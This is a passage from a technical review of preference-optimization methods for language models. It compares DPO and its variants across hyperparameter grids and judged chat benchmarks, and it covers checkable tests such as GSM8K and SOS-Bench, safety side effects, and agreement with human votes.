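The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, then one pass over about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with the same batch size, optimizer and schedule for every method. They tried at least six values of beta per method and, in most cases, four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

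Four of the methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, which means that the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are classed as pointwise because their losses also pull on each answer's score separately. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, DPO and ASFT show the contrast:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \ell_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l).$$

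ORPO and ASFT had to be modified for the comparison because both combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single step, and neither has a beta. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO as published had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 23.4% for DPO. When the researchers ran supervised fine-tuning first and then applied only ORPO's preference term, ORPO scored 24.1%, so DPO's 8.6-point lead had come from the training recipe. In the main setup, adding and tuning a beta raised ORPO's score by another 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3.

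The table gives the main results for the two Llama models. The fourth column averages each method's scores at its three best settings, which shows whether its top score depends on a single lucky run.

| Method | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, mean of best three | 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 | 10.3 | – | 2.6 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
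| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

At 8B, DPO added 16.5 points to the SFT model's length-controlled win rate, and the best of the seven alternatives added another 1.4. At 3B, no method beat DPO. The four pairwise methods are too close at 8B to rank on AlpacaEval 2, since two scores with standard errors of about 0.8 must differ by roughly 2.2 points to be told apart. ORPO's first place is especially doubtful because it drops to last among the pairwise methods when its score is averaged over its three best settings.

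The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is much larger. At 8B, pairwise methods averaged 27.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and pointwise methods 22.6. If the grouping were arbitrary, it would have a 1 in 70 chance (1.4%) of producing the largest gap of any split of the eight methods into two groups of four. It produced the largest gap on AlpacaEval 2, on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, where the judge was Kimi K2.5, a model from outside the GPT family. At 3B the evidence was mixed, with a gap of half a point in length-controlled win rate and almost none on MT-Bench.

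The search was not perfectly even, but pairwise methods did not get more attempts at 8B. In the published grids, SimPO had seven settings at that size, DPO had 18 and NCA had 36. A more serious concern is that APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at 8B with the lowest learning rate in the grid, so an even lower one might have helped them. DPO and IPO did best with the highest.

### SimPO and IPO on Mistral

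On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one, but by a smaller margin. IPO led with 24.5, while SimPO scored 23.1 and Cal-DPO 22.5. The SimPO paper's Mistral-Base setup was nearly the same, but its results look very different.

| Mistral 7B, length-controlled win rate | SimPO paper | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 24.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 23.1 |

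SimPO's 9.7-point lead over IPO became a 1.5-point deficit in the newer study, because IPO's score doubled while SimPO's hardly moved. DPO, which scored 15.1 in the SimPO paper, finished somewhere between Cal-DPO's 22.5 and IPO's 24.5 in the newer study. SimPO's largest published lead over DPO therefore shrank from 6.4 points to at most 0.6, and DPO may even have been ahead.

The most likely reason is the choice of beta. IPO did best on Mistral with a beta of 0.001 and DPO with 0.005. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues had tuned these competing methods too, but they tried no beta below 0.01 for either. Tuning may not account for the whole change, because the two studies started from different SFT models. But the newer study started from the weaker one, which makes it harder to attribute IPO's improvement to the starting point.

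SimPO did keep an advantage on Arena-Hard, scoring 22.3 on Mistral compared with 15.9 for IPO, a gap well outside the error bars. At 8B, it led DPO on Arena-Hard by a borderline 2.5 points. Ordinary Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, and SimPO also led IPO on Mistral in raw win rate, 23.3 to 21.8. Whether SimPO or IPO is better on Mistral therefore depends on the benchmark.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect tuned methods to converge. For one preference pair, DPO changes the model in the direction

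$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad \Delta = g(y_w) - g(y_l).$$

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the factor in front sets how much the pair counts. When beta is very small, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ stays close to one half, so every pair gets about the same weight. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that IPO, SimPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all approach DPO's update direction in this limit. The methods then differ mainly in step size, which the learning rate can offset. A method with a better-tuned learning rate can therefore appear to have a better formula.

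The proof requires every method to treat length the same way. SimPO divides log-probabilities by length and ordinary DPO does not, so their update directions differ whenever the two answers have different lengths. The limit also describes only single updates, and small differences can add up over a whole training run.

### Why comparing two answers may help

Suppose a model gives the chosen answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 2. The order is right, and DPO's loss is 0.31. ASFT's loss is 2.18, mostly because the rejected answer still has a positive score. If both scores fall by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, the gap and DPO's loss stay the same, but ASFT's loss drops to 0.95. ASFT therefore trains the model to move both scores for a prompt up or down together, which doesn't change their ranking.

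Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this takes up capacity the model could have used for difficult pairs. The kind of loss would then matter little for a small model on a hard task, which cannot manage the difficult pairs anyway, or for a large model on an easy task, which has capacity to spare. The gap should appear between these extremes, as it did at 8B. On an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries, and the pointwise APO-Zero came first.

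They tested the idea with tiny neural networks that scored artificial answers. When some prompts had higher scores for all their answers, pairwise losses gave better rankings in medium-sized networks but not in the smallest or largest ones. Without that difference between prompts, the two kinds of loss did equally well. These experiments support the explanation, but the evidence from real language models is weaker. After pairwise training, scores varied more from prompt to prompt at 8B, as the theory predicts, but the 3B results were mixed.

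Cal-DPO is hard to group because its loss contains both DPO's comparison of the two answers and terms that pull each answer's score towards a fixed target. If the loss causes Cal-DPO's lower score at 8B, the additional terms would have to be responsible, since the comparison is still there. This would fit the explanation above.

A cleaner test keeps a method's score formula and changes only whether the loss compares answers. The researchers did this with two more formulas, one from AlphaPO and one from f-DPO, a version of DPO. They trained Qwen2.5 models on step-by-step math solutions and averaged the results on six tests with known answers, so no judge was involved.

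| Score formula and loss | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| AlphaPO, pairwise | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| AlphaPO, pointwise | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| f-DPO, pairwise | 26.7 | 28.4 |
| f-DPO, pointwise | 26.4 | 27.5 |

Comparing the answers helped in all four cases, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. But the pairwise version of f-DPO was 3.4 and 4.4 points behind DPO, a larger gap than the gain from comparing answers with either formula. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the score formula a secondary factor. That holds for the popular methods they tuned, but a poor formula can lower scores more than a pointwise loss does. At 14B, none of the four pairwise methods in the main comparison beat DPO on these mathematics tests, though ORPO tied with it.

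In a plain-language summary of the paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons rather than broad claims that one method is best. Their conclusions cover only training on a fixed set of pairs, not methods that collect new answers during training.

### DPO's own settings

An unsuitable setting can cost more than DPO gains. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* kept the DPO loss and varied its learning rate and beta on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five shared a grid of three learning rates and three betas, which the researchers extended where better settings seemed to lie outside it. Elo ratings, here based on a judge's verdicts, measured chat quality. A rating difference of $d$ points corresponds to a probability of winning of

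$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst DPO settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, which corresponds to a 73.3% win rate. The worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point, so a team could run DPO, get a worse model and wrongly blame the method.

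The gap between best and worst is larger than a careful team would see, because the team would notice a failed run and change the settings. Each setting also had only one training seed, so some of the 295 points may be luck. But the study shows that even a carefully chosen setting can fail when used elsewhere.

Rankings of the nine shared settings agreed fairly well between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, with a correlation of 0.70, and among the three larger models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13. The setting that did best overall at 1.7B had a regret of 1.00 at 4B, on a scale where 0 is the best setting in the comparison and 1 is the worst.

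The best settings could carry over just as badly to different preference data. The main runs used Dolci, the preference data released with Olmo 3. The researchers then repeated the nine shared settings with UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. At 0.6B, the best setting on Dolci was also the best on UltraFeedback. For larger models, the best Dolci setting had a regret on UltraFeedback of 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.67 at 4B, and 1.00 at both 8B and 14B, where it was the worst of the nine.

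This affects any paper that takes DPO's settings from earlier work and tunes only its own method. DPO may perform far below what it can do on that model and data. Copying DPO's scores, as the RMiPO paper appears to have done with results from 2024, carries the same risk, since the newer method may have been tuned better. Part of the reported lead would then come from how badly the old settings fit.

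Proper tuning takes a lot of compute. The DPO runs in this study took about 8,450 hours on H100 GPUs, and the evaluations another 3,400. Two findings could reduce this. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, so researchers could drop weak settings early. In simulations based on the finished runs, search programs that chose each new setting from earlier results also did somewhat better than random search, provided they had enough compute to learn from several runs.

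Validation loss, the usual low-compute check, did not help. It measures how well the trained model fits preference pairs held back from training. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on tests with fixed answers. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. This is partly because beta appears in the loss, so losses at different betas are not on the same scale. But validation loss was still unreliable when the researchers compared only settings with the same beta.

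### Chat benchmarks as a guide to settings

The results on this question favor the leaderboards. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* scored each trained model on four chat benchmarks (Elo, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2) and on seven fixed tests, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The first two number columns in the table give the average rank correlation between pairs of tests in each group, a measure of how closely two tests agree about the best settings. The last column compares two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, on the nine shared settings.

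| Qwen3 model | Agreement among chat benchmarks | Agreement among fixed tests | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

A developer who tunes DPO on one chat benchmark will therefore usually find settings that also do well on another. Changing the judge makes little difference except on the smallest model, whose answers may be too similar in quality for the judges to tell apart. The two judges come from different companies, so bias toward a judge's own model family is unlikely to explain the results. Chat benchmarks and fixed tests differed in the same way on Llama models and with UltraFeedback.

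However, agreement between benchmarks or judges does not show that their scores are accurate. The four chat benchmarks shared a judge, so a bias toward some style would have moved all their scores together, and two different judges can have the same bias. The fixed tests cover different abilities, from mathematics to common sense, so one setting need not be best for all of them. The low correlations in that column are therefore not evidence that GSM8K is a bad test of mathematics.

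The judges also had an easier task here than in most papers on new methods. Settings that differ by up to 295 Elo points produce obviously different models. Two tuned methods may differ by only a point or two of win rate, and the high agreement in the table doesn't show that judges can reliably rank methods that close.

Tuning for chat can also move a model away from the settings that suit other abilities. At 4B, the best learning rate for the chat benchmarks was 0.0000004, and the best for the fixed tests was five times as high. The study recommends using several chat benchmarks when the goal is conversation, then checking for losses on each fixed test. Where judges disagree, it recommends adding human assessment before any important decision.

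### Twenty variants on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* tested more variants than the other studies but did not tune them individually. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and each of 19 modifications, using five seeds per method. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and the evaluation used its 1,319 test problems. Answers to these problems are either right or wrong, so a judge's preferences could not affect the result.

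None of the 19 modifications was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Because one result among many can look significant by chance, the study used the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual 5% threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. ORPO came closest at 53.9%. Its 4.1-point lead had a p-value of 0.013, which would have been significant in a single comparison but missed the corrected threshold. SimPO was the only method that differed significantly from DPO, scoring 38.2%, 11.5 points lower.

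A variant that was not significantly better may still be better. With five seeds each, a variant whose runs varied as much as DPO's would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test. Most published improvements are smaller, so the study could not have confirmed them even if they were real. The results do make large gains on this task unlikely, at least with these settings.

SimPO's poor result may also come from its settings. The study lists a beta of 0.1 and a SimPO margin of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues advise a beta of 2.0 to 2.5. SimPO reaches its target when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta$, the margin divided by beta. With a beta of 2.5 and a margin of 1.4, one of the original settings, that gap is 0.56. With the study's settings it is 5, so the typical token in the chosen answer would have to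 be about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. Ordinary pairs never come near this, so training keeps pushing the model almost equally hard on all of them, however well it has learned them.

Tuned results from the same model family support this. In the mathematics experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO worked best on Qwen2.5 with a beta of 20, and it finished only 1.3 points behind DPO on both the 7B and the 14B model. If SimPO ran with a beta of 0.1 in the 20-variant study, the 11.5-point deficit reflects that setting more than the method itself. Using the same settings for every method does not tune them equally, because the same value can have very different effects in two losses.

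The study also compared a smaller group of methods on larger models, again on GSM8K, and the order reversed.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO rose from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B, while SFT fell from first to last. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA probably didn't cause the reversal, since it made little difference at 3B, where the methods ranked in the same order as at 1.5B.

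Much of the reversal may reflect how the answers are formatted. The scores use a strict count, which accepts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. A more flexible way of finding the final number lowers SimPO's 7B score by 4.9 points, to about 80.9, and raises SFT's by 3.9, to about 80.3. SimPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The study found an extreme case at 3B, where the untrained model scored 10.7% by the strict count and 62.9% by the flexible one.

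SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points at 7B. On 1,319 problems, that is about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Each result also seems to come from effectively one training run, because of a bug the study found in its own software.

The bug was that the chosen seed never reached the part of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, that distributes training examples among GPUs. Runs with different seeds therefore saw the same examples in the same order and produced identical models, which made the results look perfectly stable. After fixing the bug, the study reran five methods at 1.5B and 3B. The rankings held, but scores now varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2.0 points. At 7B, the reported standard deviation for DPO and SimPO is still 0.0, which is what the bug would produce.

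The study warns that other work may have the same problem. When a paper reports several seeds with almost no variation between them, readers should check whether the seeds changed anything.

GSM8K is also a narrow test of preference optimization. At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but 0.5 points apart on the harder MATH problems, which the models had not trained on. A variant that improves open-ended conversation might show no benefit on either test.

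### Modifications that may still help

Other comparisons are more favorable to the modifications. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, sorted published changes to DPO into seven kinds and tested them within a common framework. Four of the seven helped, including length normalization. The study also combines the useful changes into a new method, so the researchers had an interest in finding some that worked. The results are still evidence against the view that every change to DPO's loss is cosmetic.

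Many developers cannot run a large search over settings, so Ahrabian and colleagues (2024), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment*, compared how well methods do over a range of settings as well as at their best. Length-normalized methods were more robust, and they propose adding the same normalization to DPO.

Being less sensitive to settings is a different kind of improvement from reaching a higher peak score. Suppose two methods both reach 28 with perfect settings, but an ordinary choice gives 26 with one and 20 with the other. An equal-tuning comparison with a large grid would score them equally, yet a team that can do only three runs should prefer the first. SimPO may be an example, since its score on Mistral was stable while IPO's depended heavily on beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that using a reference model also helped with stability, making methods less likely to deteriorate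 when the ratio of learning rate to beta was wrong. DPO with length normalization combines this use of a reference model with the length normalization found in SimPO.

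## Do leaderboard gains appear on tasks with checkable answers?

If preference training makes a model's answers better, some of the improvement should also appear on tests that need no judge. In several studies that report both kinds of score for the same models, DPO raises an SFT model's chat score by 5 to 28 points, while scores for knowledge, instruction following and safety usually change by less than five points and sometimes fall.

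### SOS-Bench before and after DPO

Feuer and colleagues, whose experiments on judges and style came up earlier, also combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, short for Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark. It has 152,380 questions with known answers and produces three scores:

- World knowledge covers 22,550 questions. The name is loose, since they include mathematics, coding and logic as well as facts.
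- Instruction following covers only 740 questions, most of them from IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit.
- Safety covers 129,090 questions about social bias, toxic language and harmful requests. One test, WMDP, asks about dangerous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model can gain a little safety by forgetting things.

The table gives scores for Llama-3-8B models after SFT on three different data sets, and again after DPO training on UltraFeedback.

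| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The 95% intervals are ±0.5 points for each knowledge score, about ±3.5 for instruction following and ±0.3 for safety. If we treat the scores before and after as independent, the margins of error for a change are about 0.7, 5 and 0.4 points respectively. All three knowledge losses exceed the margin, but none of the changes in instruction following do. The safety gain is well above the margin with Magpie (5.0 points), slightly above it with UltraChat (0.6) and about equal to it with Tulu (0.4).

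The intervals leave out variation between training seeds, and including it could change the smaller results. The instruction-following test is also so small that it would probably not detect a real improvement of three points.

The Arena-Hard gains also depend on the judge. *LSC-DPO* used GPT-4.1 as the judge in the SimPO paper's Llama-3-Base setup, which closely resembles the UltraChat row, and found that such gains disappeared.

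An appendix compares DPO with four other methods, all starting from the UltraChat model.

| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

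Every method raised the Arena-Hard score, but none improved knowledge, instruction following and safety together. ORPO preserved the model's knowledge but lowered its safety score by 4.8 points. Among the five methods, those with higher Arena-Hard scores tended to score lower on knowledge and instruction following (rank correlation of −0.9 for each). Five methods are too few to establish a rule, and several of the differences are within the margin of error. The pattern could also mean that some methods changed the model more, which raised its Arena-Hard score and lowered its other scores.

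The appendix differs from the main results in two places. The UltraChat model's starting Arena-Hard score is 9.2 in the main results but 4.4 in the appendix. Its safety score after DPO is 48.5 in the main results but 46.8 in the appendix, which lists 48.5 as the score for IPO, so it is unclear whether DPO made this model slightly safer or slightly less safe.

### What the correlations can tell us

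Feuer and colleagues also compared the rankings of eight leading models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM are collections of tests that mostly have right answers. The intervals below are not in the paper. They come from the usual approximation for a correlation $r$ among $n$ models:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

| Benchmarks compared | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
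|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

Eight models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.81. Choosing only leading models also tends to lower correlations, because their scores are close together.

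Even if the figures are accurate, a low correlation between Arena-Hard and LiveBench may mean that the judge is wrong or that the two benchmarks measure different things. The second explanation is better supported, because the human votes also correlate only moderately with LiveBench (0.65) and HELM (0.68). Arena-Hard's correlation with the votes is 0.81. If it were just an imperfect copy of them, with errors unrelated to ability, we would expect its correlation to be about 0.81 × 0.65 = 0.53 with LiveBench and 0.81 × 0.68 = 0.55 with HELM. The actual figures are 0.51 and 0.40. The first is very close to the expected value, and the second is lower, but not by enough to mean much with eight models.

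A larger comparison suggests that human preferences can be predicted without judging a model's own answers. Liu and colleagues combined IFEval with AlignEval, which scores a model on how often its choices between answers match existing preference labels. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena across 23 models. This isn't evidence that answer keys alone would do as well, because IFEval supplies only part of the score and AlignEval relies on earlier preferences.

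These correlations are weak evidence about a new training method, because they compare finished models from different developers, which differ in size, data and much else. The scores before and after DPO are better evidence, because the starting model is the same.

### Is knowledge a measure of honesty?

Feuer and colleagues count one model as more honest than another if it scores significantly higher on world knowledge. They accept that there is more to honesty than knowledge, but argue that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. However, this measure doesn't cover whether a model admits when it doesn't know something, as an honest model would.

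In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) show how far the two can diverge. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five methods meant to make its answers more factual, and tested it on 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA. The table shows the starting model and two of the methods. FLAME uses DPO on pairs ranked partly by factual accuracy, and FactGRPO uses reinforcement learning with a reward for supported claims.

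| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34 | 154 | 812 |
| After FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 |
| After FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 |

A test that counts only right answers would rank FactGRPO first and FLAME last, although FactGRPO gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the starting model and FLAME gave the fewest of the three. Counting wrong answers doesn't directly measure honesty either, since a model can be sincerely mistaken. The small loss of knowledge after DPO in SOS-Bench is a real drawback, but it therefore doesn't show that the models became less honest.

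None of the five methods significantly raised accuracy on SimpleQA or on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. FLAME and FactAlign, which uses KTO, changed TruthfulQA accuracy by less than two points. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with small adapters and less compute than the original papers, so longer training might still help.

They also rebuilt FLAME at 70 billion parameters. FLAME again made biographies more accurate, but it lowered the chat score. The original paper had reported no loss of helpfulness, with a 51.2% win rate on AlpacaEval against a model trained with ordinary SFT and DPO. In the reproduction, the win rate was only 37.7%. The researchers had to replace the unreleased reward models and the retired judge, which may explain part of the drop.

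### Newer models

Two technical reports from the Allen Institute for AI give scores after each training stage for models much stronger than those in SOS-Bench. *Tulu 3* (2024) used a length-normalized version of DPO on about 350,000 preference pairs. *Olmo 3* covers Instruct models, which are ordinary chat models, and Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The table shows how many points each score changed from SFT to DPO. MMLU and PopQA test knowledge. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

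| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | PopQA | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | +21.1 | +2.8 | 0.0 | +8.3 | −5.9 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | +23.3 | +4.4 | −2.3 | +0.5 | −5.4 |
| Tulu 3, 405B | +19.4 | +2.2 | −0.3 | +2.6 | −2.2 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | +21.5 | +2.0 | +4.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 32B | +27.5 | +2.9 | +4.8 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | +6.7 | −0.1 | +3.9 | −2.0 | +1.9 |
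| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | +9.5 | −0.1 | +3.9 | −3.3 | +0.5 |

The loss of knowledge found in SOS-Bench does not hold across these seven models. MMLU scores rose or stayed flat in all of them, and PopQA scores fell noticeably in only one. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9.3 points for the 8B Tulu model and 12.2 for the 70B one. Math scores also improved in most cases. The 8B Tulu model rose from 31.5 to 42.0 on the MATH test, although the 405B model lost 3.5 points.

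The Olmo 3 Instruct models gained more than 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 but almost nothing on IFEval. The Think models' small drops on IFEval may be noise. Rerunning the test on the same model gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the limited number of prompts adds uncertainty. The 32B Think model's drop is also 3.3 points in one table of the Olmo 3 report but 1.4 in another.

Safety fell in four of the seven models, including all three sizes of Tulu 3, while the chat score rose by about 20 points or more. These models already had very high safety scores after SFT, and the 8B Tulu model still scored 87.2 after DPO, against 75.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. About a tenth of the DPO prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct came from safety data sets, but the 32B model still lost 3.2 points on safety.

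The most extreme case is a comparison model in *Tulu 3*, an 8B model trained on Magpie data. It had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score of the eight models in its table, 49.0, and the lowest safety score, 46.4. It scored 38.8 on IFEval and 5.1 on MATH, while the finished 8B Tulu model scored 82.4 and 43.7. *Tulu 3* attributes many of the lowest scores to formatting failures and repetition, so the model may be more capable than these numbers suggest.

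The developers of both families chose their preference data and settings partly by their results on checkable tests. Their models therefore show that a large chat gain can come with better knowledge and mathematics when a team selects for both kinds of score, but not that this happens when a team selects for the chat score alone. One of the Olmo 3 data experiments suggests otherwise. Switching to newer pairs judged by GPT-4.1 sharply raised the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered IFEval from 84.5 to 80.8 and MMLU from 69.4 to 67.6.

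All of these results compare DPO with no preference training. There is much less evidence on whether newer variants beat DPO on checkable tasks, and the study that tested 20 variants on school mathematics found none that clearly did.

### How checkable is safety?

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), an older study, found much worse side effects. The researchers trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on Anthropic's HH dialogues, using SFT followed by either DPO or reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% and agreement with stereotyped statements rose by 150%, and most of both changes came from SFT. But the models got better at recognizing immoral acts, and with DPO the share they missed fell from 56.8% to 40.3%.

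A greater tendency to agree may explain both of the last two results. The stereotype test used only biased statements, so agreeing always counted as bias. The ethics test used only immoral acts and asked whether each was against human morality, so the right answer was always "yes". A model that had merely learned to agree more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. The researchers suggest that training on helpfulness data makes models more inclined to agree with users.

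Many other safety tests ask a model to respond freely to a risky request, and at scale another language model usually decides whether the response is harmful. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 such judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. A safety score may therefore reflect the judge's built-in definition of safety more than the developer's. Grading factual answers this way has a similar weakness. When Amatya and colleagues regraded free-form TruthfulQA answers with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o, up to a third of the labels changed. Multiple-choice tests and IFEval avoid this problem because a program can mark them.

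Chat scores are a poor substitute for even imperfect safety tests. Feuer and colleagues analysed Arena-Hard verdicts and found that the judge's safety ratings shared only about 4% of their variance with the common factors behind its ratings of correctness, completeness, style and conciseness. Most technical questions give a model little chance to be unsafe, so a win rate on them provides almost no information about how it would handle a dangerous request.

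### What an answer key misses

Preference training may be meant to improve qualities that no answer key covers, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice suits the person who asked. A method that improved only those would show no gain on SOS-Bench and still be worth using. Flat scores on checkable tasks therefore don't refute a claim that a model has become more pleasant or useful to talk to, but they do count against broader claims. Feuer and colleagues list papers that, based on judged scores, claim in their abstracts to improve reasoning, accuracy or harmlessness.

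A model can also improve on tasks with checkable answers without a higher leaderboard score, as the 32B Instruct model in *Olmo 3* did in mathematics. The 32B Think model scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, and the same after DPO and a long run of reinforcement learning. Over those stages, its safety score rose from 64.8 to 83.6, and its score on IFBench, a newer test of following precise instructions, rose from 37.0 to 68.1.

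Training only on checkable tasks can lower chat scores. When the Olmo developers ran reinforcement learning on IFEval-style instructions alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval 2 scores. When they trained on a mixture of tasks that included a judge's reward for chat, the model did about as well on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval 2 score. They think the judge's reward kept the answers well formed, which a program that only checks constraints cannot do.

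## Do human raters confirm the gains?

Human votes are the best available check on a judge's scores for qualities that no answer key covers. In 2024, these votes seemed to support the leaderboards. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's and found a rank correlation of 0.94 for raw win rates and 0.98 with length control. They knew of no other benchmark that came as close to the human ranking. The improvement from length control had a p-value of 0.07, so it is less certain than the high correlation itself.

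SimPO also did well with voters. Meng and colleagues relied only on automatic scores while developing their SimPO version of Gemma-2-9B-it, then entered it on Chatbot Arena to find out whether people agreed. It had reached 25th place by September 16, 2024, the highest of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while Google's original model ranked 36th.

This is good evidence that preference training made the model more popular, but not that SimPO made it more popular than DPO would have. Meng and colleagues also trained a DPO version on the same kind of data, and it scored 58.9 on Arena-Hard against SimPO's 59.1. They report entering only the SimPO version, so voters never compared the two methods.

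The judge also seems to have overrated the SimPO model. Its length-controlled win rate implies that it would beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo 72.4% of the time if their answers were equally long. But on Chatbot Arena, that version of GPT-4 Turbo ranked 16th in August 2024, and the SimPO model ranked 25th a month later.

### Lower correlations with newer models

Liu and colleagues recalculated the correlations in November 2025 for 23 models, using Chatbot Arena's rankings from April 18, 2025. Every benchmark agreed less with the human votes than its developers had reported at release. The table gives each benchmark's rank correlation with two versions of the human ranking.

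| Benchmark | Style-controlled human ranking | Plain human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.761 | 0.839 |
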